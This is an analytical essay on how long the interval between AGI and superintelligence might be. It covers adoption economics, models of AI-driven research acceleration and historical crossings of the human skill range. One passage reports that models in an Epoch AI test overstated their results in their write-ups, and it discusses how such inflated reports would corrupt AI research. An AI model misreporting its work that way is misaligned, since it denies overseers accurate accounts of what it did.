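In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their position develops an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which also classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

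Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. A hundred times as many promising drugs would not make any one trial shorter. They ask whether regulators could safely speed up testing, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. They also mention the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. People can change these rules, but it usually takes years.

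They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap slows adoption, and regulators don't control it. A company can hand work on a program with good tests to AI fairly soon, but if it can't tell whether the AI's business plan is any good, it has to keep paying someone to judge it.

Current economic figures fit this picture. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the stock market boom that accompanied it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output.

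These figures measure demand, meaning spending on building AI and spending by shareholders because they feel richer. They leave out any gains in workers' productivity from AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital together. Adjusted for how hard firms are working their existing staff and machines, it grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

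In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that firms fall into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI, with little result yet. Most have not adopted it on any real scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains. He expected American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Output per worker would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in a little over seven at 10%, so even the Silicon Valley figure would be much slower than Christiano's four-year doubling unless the workforce also grew rapidly.

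All this describes AI that still has large gaps, which firms have to rearrange their work around. Furman also said that firms were using only a small part of what existing models could do, so there would be plenty to gain even if AI stopped improving. An AGI in the strict sense might be much easier to adopt, because it could read the old documents, learn the awkward software and ask colleagues what to do, as a new employee does. Adoption could therefore be quicker than it has been for current models, at least in office work that no law reserves for people. Clinical trials, building permits and power stations would still take time.

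### Laboratories as the first employers

AI laboratories avoid most of these delays. They can use a new model before they release it, they already have the computers and the engineers who understand it, and they need no regulator's permission to let it write code or plan experiments. Progress towards ASI requires AI to do useful work inside a few companies, which could happen while hospitals and law firms are still deciding whether to buy it.

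Laboratories may also be willing to pay far more than an ordinary wage, since better research can give them a lead over their competitors. Suppose a laboratory values an hour of an AI researcher's work at $1,000, while other employers will pay $50 for an hour of ordinary work. Both face an AGI that starts at $10,000 an hour:

| Yearly fall in price | Laboratory buys after | Other employers buy after | Laboratory's head start |
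|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.7 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Thirteenfold | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The head start is ln(1,000 / 50) / ln(f), so it doesn't depend on how expensive the first AGI is. Any delay from regulation or reorganisation would add to it. A laboratory could pay many times a human salary for an AI researcher if the work were worth that much, so AI Impacts seems too strict in linking an intelligence explosion through ordinary AI development to AI at human cost.

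Even laboratories have limited budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A laboratory that spent a tenth of that on AI researchers at $10,000 an hour could buy 100,000 hours of work a quarter, equal to the work of about 200 full-time researchers. That would help a large laboratory but probably not transform it. A year later, after a tenfold fall in price, the same money would buy the work of 2,000. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenth of the new budget would buy the work of 8,000.

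Computers that are running automated researchers can't train new models or run experiments at the same time, so a laboratory would have to divide its computing power among these uses. If laboratories kept a large share of new computing power for research, as Genewein and colleagues think possible, less would be left for customers. Prices might then fall more slowly, and the economic effects would come later even as research sped up.

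Slow adoption could still delay ASI by leaving laboratories with less money. Laboratories pay for computers with revenue from customers and money from investors, and investors expect revenue eventually. According to Feng, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow in July 2026, meaning it spent more cash than it took in, even though its revenue had grown strongly. If disappointing sales stopped spending on computers from growing, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of three. That delay is much shorter than the decades a whole economy can take to adopt a new technology.

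Suppose the first AGI costs $10,000 an hour and the price falls tenfold a year. Laboratories begin to use it widely after a year. If its research leads to ASI a year after that, ASI would arrive about four months before ordinary employers could afford the original AGI, so most of them would not have employed a human-level machine by then.

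## How AI research done by AI could shorten the interval

The last example simply assumed that AGI would need a year of research to produce ASI. When AIs do the research, each improvement they find makes them more numerous or more able, but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if their total research ability grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't.

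### From better software to more researchers

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run AI systems that look for better software, including training methods, network designs, training data and the tools around a model. If these systems found a way to do the same work with half the computation, the laboratory could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips or put the saving into a more capable model. Either way, it would get more research done the following month.

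Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating in this way without new hardware. New chips need factories that take years to build, so an explosion that doesn't require new chips might be over very quickly.

Forethought illustrates the loop with an AGI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AGIs need four and a half months. Efficiency keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

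Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two AGIs write three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, as in Chalmers's example of the chip designers. The research gets harder in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

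### A model with one unknown

Economists summarise this with the returns to research, or *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *r* is about 0.6 in the example where progress slows down and about 1.7 in the one where it speeds up.

Let *S* be software efficiency, which equals 1 when AI takes over all the research. If cumulative effort also starts at 1, the definition of *r* makes *S* equal to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*. With fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to *S*, so effort accumulates in proportion to *S* too. Combining the two gives

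growth rate of S = g₀ × S^(1 − 1/r)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of full automation. If *r* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and efficiency grows at a constant rate. Above 1, growth accelerates as *S* rises, and below 1 it slows down.

For an example, assume that ASI needs software a thousand times as efficient as the first AGI's, which is about ten doublings. Before automation, efficiency triples every year, as in Genewein and colleagues' estimate, and at that pace a thousandfold gain takes 6.3 years. Full automation then makes growth five times as fast:

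| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 43 days | 12 days | 0.7 years |
| 1 | 46 days | 46 days | 1.3 years |
| 0.8 | 50 days | 240 days | 3.4 years |

By the end of the last case, the AI researchers are making slightly slower progress than people made before automation. This is possible because the numbers of human researchers and chips were growing every year, while the model keeps the number of chips fixed.

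The thousandfold distance and the fivefold starting speed are both assumptions, and nobody has measured either. The starting speed affects every case equally. If full automation only doubled the pace, each interval would be 2.5 times as long. The distance matters in a less obvious way:

| Gain needed for ASI | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |
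| Thousandfold | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Millionfold | 0.9 | 2.5 | 22 |

If ASI is a tenfold gain away, it arrives within about seven months in all three cases, so the dispute over *r* hardly matters. A millionfold gain would take anywhere from one year to two decades, depending on *r*. The estimates of how much effective compute separates a median person from an exceptional one ranged from less than 100-fold to about 10,000-fold, so *r* probably matters a good deal, though less than in the bottom row.

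Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a richer model of the same kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The result depended mainly on the initial speed-up, the returns to research and how far software is from its physical limits. They estimated a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year.

The simple model also leaves out the work that researchers duplicate when many of them work in parallel. Suppose that, because of this duplication, twice as many researchers get only 41% more done. The tipping point stays at 1, because human researchers duplicate work too, so any estimate of *r* from past research already includes some of this waste. But each gain in efficiency now changes the pace of research less, whether the pace is speeding up or slowing down. The interval lengthens from 0.7 to 0.9 years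 at *r* = 1.25, and shortens from 3.4 to two years at *r* = 0.8.

### Research that gets harder

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. These declines don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because they don't show that *r* is below 1. Eighteen times as many researchers is about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so *r* for chips was around five, meaning that each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density.

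For software, Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in games and similar tasks | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is a rough calculation, in which the median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Headcount is a poor measure of research effort because the average researcher may have become better or worse. The image recognition estimate covers the computing power needed to train a system, but the loop depends more on the computing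 power needed to run one.

These estimates also miss some kinds of progress. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities can be worth more than doing old tasks with less computing power. Forethought thinks each of these might double *r*, and its best guess is 1 to 4. It then lowers this to 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing.

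That range is too wide to show how long the interval would be. In the thousandfold example, the interval is about four months at *r* = 2 and 180 years at *r* = 0.5. The actual interval at *r* = 0.5 would be shorter, because laboratories would keep buying chips and better hardware would soon matter more than software. If *r* is low, the interval therefore depends on how fast the supply of chips grows, as it would without the loop.

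*r* must also eventually fall to zero, because any given computer has some best possible software. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human level. Training the first AI that can automate all AI research will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that software could still improve a lot.

### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

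Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips. A laboratory with a million AI systems doing research but no more computing power than before might have far more ideas than it could test.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. The higher σ is, the more easily extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a laboratory adds labour without adding any chips. Its research output rises by these factors:

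| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, for frontier AI research. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI could keep speeding up its own research. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, so extra labour adds almost nothing without more computing power. They had little data on research computing or wages.

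The two answers differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, every gain in efficiency reduces the compute each experiment needs, and the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers. But if they can learn only from models nearly as large as the best current one, each experiment always takes up about the same share of the cluster, so better software improves the experiments without increasing their number.

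Forethought gives reasons to think that researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch design flaws before a run starts, stop the run once the result is clear, and compare that result with every earlier one. They could also work more on instructions and tools for existing models, which take little computing power to test.

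But some methods work only at large scale, so each new generation of chips may also have helped past researchers by putting new, easy discoveries within reach. If hardware stops growing, these discoveries will run out, and *r* could fall well below its historical value however clever the researchers are. Forethought considers this an open question.

A middle position, σ = 1, still makes acceleration considerably harder. If labour has a weight of one half and the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the labour raises research output by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of two-thirds and labour one third, which cuts effective returns about threefold, to below 1. The post proposes testing such assumptions directly, for example by giving researchers randomly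 chosen computing budgets and measuring their progress. Such experiments would probably teach us more than another analysis of old data, because labour and computing power nearly always grew together in the past.

Training takes time as well as chips. In the example with *r* = 1.25, the thousandfold gain takes about 250 days, less than three training runs of 90 days each. To keep that pace, laboratories would have to shorten their runs or improve their models without retraining them. If software became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut its runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Forethought expects retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems plausible, but doublings that take only 12 days are hard to believe if every new model needs even a month of training.

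### Before AI can do the whole job

All of this assumes that AI already does every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* looks at the earlier stage, when some tasks still need people. Better technology then lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose doubling the level of technology doubles the research each chip does, but cuts the human share only from 20% to 14%. People soon become the bottleneck, because they can't keep up with the extra AI researchers. Giving AI a new ability can then be worth more than running many extra copies of it. The paper leaves the scarcity of chips for experiments and training to later work, so it may overestimate how fast progress would be.

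*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies data as a possible bottleneck, besides human labour and the chips needed for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. A shortage of any of these could weaken the loop in which AI improves AI. A laboratory with brilliant AI researchers and spare chips could still struggle to improve its models at tasks for which it lacked good training data.

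### Progress at Anthropic in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for outsiders to look for its effects. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

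The published evidence comes mainly from one index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models rose on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors'.

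Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, when it released Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Including its unreleased models, which only Anthropic has data on, makes a lasting change of pace more likely. The difference matters because only a lasting change keeps bringing ASI closer at the faster rate.

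If the change lasts, it shortens the interval even without an intelligence explosion. At twice the usual growth rate of effective compute, a thousandfold gain takes eighteen months instead of three years.

METR staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it (also reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but they thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Reasoning models may be one such factor. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, seemingly because reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they can explain only part of any further acceleration after October 2025.

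Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which relied on redacted material. The estimate is an informed judgement by people who saw much more than they could publish, so it deserves some weight, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

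### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up AI researchers by much more than that, because they speed up only the software part of effective compute (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Given Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors, software would have to improve about three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

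Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour has increased, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that each Anthropic researcher now does about ten days' work in a day.

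Staff at Anthropic informally reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, but people are bad at estimating such figures. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce is more objective evidence. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa's claim is compatible with a tenfold increase, but it is much weaker than a claim that output has risen tenfold.

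Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour increased. When AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli's equation gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research computing a weight of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and AI would be responsible for 44% of the acceleration (55% of METR's 80%).

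This objection also affects what we can infer about bottlenecks from the result. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running out of experiments to learn from. He argues that this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, since extra labour would have achieved nothing at σ = 0. But if Anthropic's researchers got many more chips for experiments over the same period, we would expect a doubling even at σ = 0. Figures for Anthropic's research computing over time would help to settle this, and would be more useful than another estimate of the overall speed-up.

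The result showed that AI was much better at research than Davidson had expected. Davidson treats this as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but not as proof that an explosion is coming. It is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of experiments could begin to matter later, and some new algorithms may work only with larger training runs. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

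### How much research AI does by itself

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if the ratings are somewhat generous, the share rose very quickly.

The figure is a share of the work, though, and doesn't directly measure speed. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that finished 26% of its work instantly and did the rest at the old pace would be only about 35% faster. Anthropic's researchers also use Claude for the work they lead themselves, so the actual gain could be much larger. It could also be smaller, if the work Claude leads is less important than the rest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training,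 although researchers saw "signs of life".

Choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of research to hand over to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. A project involves many such choices in sequence, so an AI that often chooses badly could still waste many expensive experiments.

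Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

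This test resembles the loop in the model more closely than the others do, because it requires a new idea as well as competent engineering. But it covers only one problem, and a laboratory could spend far more on experiments than Epoch AI did. It also doesn't measure how well AI helps people, which is how AI made most of its contributions to research in 2026. An AI that failed the test completely could still let a human researcher try ten times as many ideas.

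Work without a clear score seems to be even harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In its two case studies, agents worked on unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

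An AI that reports better results than it got is a particular problem for the loop. As long as people check the work, they can throw out a bad result. If later AI researchers build on it instead, they may run many experiments on an idea that never worked, and *r* would be lower than we would estimate by counting their discoveries.

AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them also affect the interval differently. If AI helps researchers before AGI, it can bring both AGI and ASI closer without changing the interval much. AI could also replace researchers before AGI, as in the ten-skill example. The loop would then be running, and some of the work towards ASI would be done, before the interval began.

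## How long AI took to pass through the human range in particular skills

All of those models depend on a figure for how much better ASI is than AGI, which nobody has measured. In several single skills, though, machines have already gone from a beginner's level to that of the best people or beyond. The recorded times range from three years to about fifty.

Most of them come from a set of case studies by AI Impacts:

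| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956: beats novices | 1994: draws six games with the world champion | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957: has a beginner's rating | 2006: has a higher rating than any human | 49 |
| Go | By 1987: beats beginners | 2017: beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beats a new player | 2018: beats a strong professional | About 20 |
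| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996: slightly worse than eye specialists | 2016: level with eye specialists | About 20 |
| Recognising ImageNet photographs | 2012: beats untrained people | 2015: beats a trained person | 3 |

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, recalls being convinced by the argument that AI would pass ordinary and exceptional people at almost the same time. Grace's chess data suggested otherwise, since programs took about as long as computers had existed to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. But each figure in the table depends on the choice of a beginner, an expert and a way of comparing them with a machine, and some of those choices change the answer by decades.

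### Choosing the beginner and the expert

Chess has the best data because players have numerical ratings, called Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating by 2020 was 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program probably played at about 800, according to a graph whose source AI Impacts couldn't find. It dates the end to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. Many people would date the end to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That would make the crossing nine years shorter, but a player can win a match against a higher-rated opponent.

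In Go, the date when AI passed the best human players is clearer than the date when it passed beginners. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Early Go programs didn't play in tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that they were better than beginners by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing took somewhere between 30 and 49 years.

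In draughts, the dates when AI entered and left the human range are both unclear. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television. It dates the end to 1994, when a program called Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew from the match because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him. If the end date requires proof that no human could do better, it moves to 2007, when researchers worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position, and the crossing would have taken 51 years.

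The StarCraft figure does not extend to the best human players. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the interval when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who had finished about thirteenth in that year's main competition. Ten months later, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), so a few people were still better. The interval also starts with one game and ends with its sequel, which AlphaStar played.

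It isn't clear that AlphaStar beat MaNa by playing better in the usual sense. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa 2019) reports that in one game AlphaStar averaged 180 commands a minute and MaNa 270, but many of MaNa's commands did nothing useful. AlphaStar played fastest in battles, where it reached about 500 perfectly accurate commands a minute. Korzekwa couldn't find a human who clearly exceeded 450 in battle. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once. MaNa beat a later version that had to look at one part of the map at a time, as people do, although that version had also trained for only half as long. Under strict limits on speed and vision, the date when AI passed the top of the human range would be later than 2018.

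ImageNet's three years depend on even less human data. The test gives a person or program five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner standard on five people, including AI Impacts staff, who got between 11% and 26% of the photographs wrong, with a median of 19%. The expert was one person who had practised on a few hundred photographs and got 5.1% wrong. A neural network called AlexNet passed the median beginner in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the expert in 2015 with 4.5%. If AI Impacts had used the best of its five beginners as the standard, AlexNet wouldn't have qualified and the crossing would have been shorter.

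Nobody trains for years to label photographs, so a talented and dedicated person might do much better than a 5.1% error rate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used the same kind of data, treats 5.1% as the score of an average human. It counts AI as superhuman only from 2017, when a program made half as many errors. The point at which AI Impacts says AI left the human range is therefore the middle of that range according to the other project.

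The eye disease figure depends on how one combines two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that a test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson estimates that AI took about ten years to cross the human range, though the two programs are twenty years apart. The correct answers in these tests came from several specialists' pooled opinions, so a program that noticed something all of them had missed would have been marked wrong.

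### From good to best

The interval between AGI and ASI begins with a machine at the level of a median person, so a crossing measured from beginner level may cover too much. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the yearly winners of a Swedish rating list of chess programs. The list begins in 1984, when the top program had 1631 points, slightly more than an average player's 1500 or so. Getting from there to Rybka's 2902 took 22 years, less than half the time of the whole crossing from beginner level. Programs gained about 58 points a year, and at this rate the last stretch, from professional level at around 2200 to Kasparov's 2851, would have taken eleven years.

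The right figure depends on who counts as the median person. The 1500 rating describes people who play chess, and the median adult is probably much closer to the beginner.

AI has sometimes taken a decade or more to cross the upper part of the human range. In 1962 Samuel's draughts program beat Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut championship four years later. IBM exaggerated Nealey's skill, but he was not a beginner, and Chinook's draw with Tinsley came 32 years after that match. In limit poker, where the rules fix the size of bets, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years between a program that was better than average in 1997 and one that nobody could beat in 2015. The interval would be ten years if it ended in 2007, when a different program beat a team of six professionals. For eye disease, the crossing took twenty years, even though the first program was nearly as good as the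 specialists.

This evidence doesn't suggest that AI slows down when it reaches the best humans. By July 2020 the top chess program was rated 3558, 656 points more than Rybka in 2006. Programs gained about 47 points a year after passing the best humans, compared with 58 a year before. Rybka would score about 2% against the 2020 program. Chess programs seem to have taken decades to pass through the human range because the range is wide and they improved at a fairly steady pace.

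### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

AI passed through the human range in mathematical proof in a few years, while mathematicians spend their whole careers improving at it. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

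Some systems were well ahead of that description in 2024. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, thinks AI would have won gold in that year's school mathematics contest with a luckier set of problems. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that it solved the geometry by brute force in nineteen seconds, but that the contest happened to include two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, which were much harder for it.

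Early in 2026, AI began to solve open math problems, though not very hard ones. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that these were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad problem, which a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. Litt found models good at proving inequalities, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. He doubted that AI had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two.

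In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. OpenAI published ten more proofs in August. In September it published the Navier–Stokes proof, on a question that had been open for roughly 90 years, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026). In October it released 706 significant results at once.

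On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, independent mathematicians had checked it with several different programs. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

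In 2023, AI models were worse than many adults at addition. Less than four years later, and less than two years after reaching Olympiad gold, AI was solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

The end point is as debatable as Deep Blue's match, because Alpöge did more than hand Claude the problem. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he started the search in an easier setting and then moved it to one where he thought he might combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a very good mathematician can do with AI than of what AI can do alone. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it is correct, at least one person could prove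 the hypothesis without AI.

The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of what AI can do with little help, because thousands of agents searched for it in parallel. But The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tried the same model on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, hadn't expected the model to solve any. In late 2026, AI looks better than nearly every mathematician at proving clearly stated conjectures, and better than all of them on some problems. It still fails at many problems, as mathematicians do.

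### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

Skills like draughts are a poor guide to today's pace, because AI now reaches human level on new tests much sooner. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, gives the example of tests released in 1998, on which machines didn't match people until 2015. The time machines took to reach human level got shorter and shorter on later tests.

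ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, is an extreme case. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, a result the foundation verified. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

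These eight months aren't comparable with the 49 years for chess. People can solve all the games, so a perfect score shows that a model has matched them on this test, but the test can't measure how far it could surpass them. The talk's figures aren't comparable either, because they measure the time from a test's release to human level, and most of that time falls before the human range begins. Both are good evidence that AI now reaches human level quickly, but they don't show how long it stays there.

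### Whether AI research is like proving theorems

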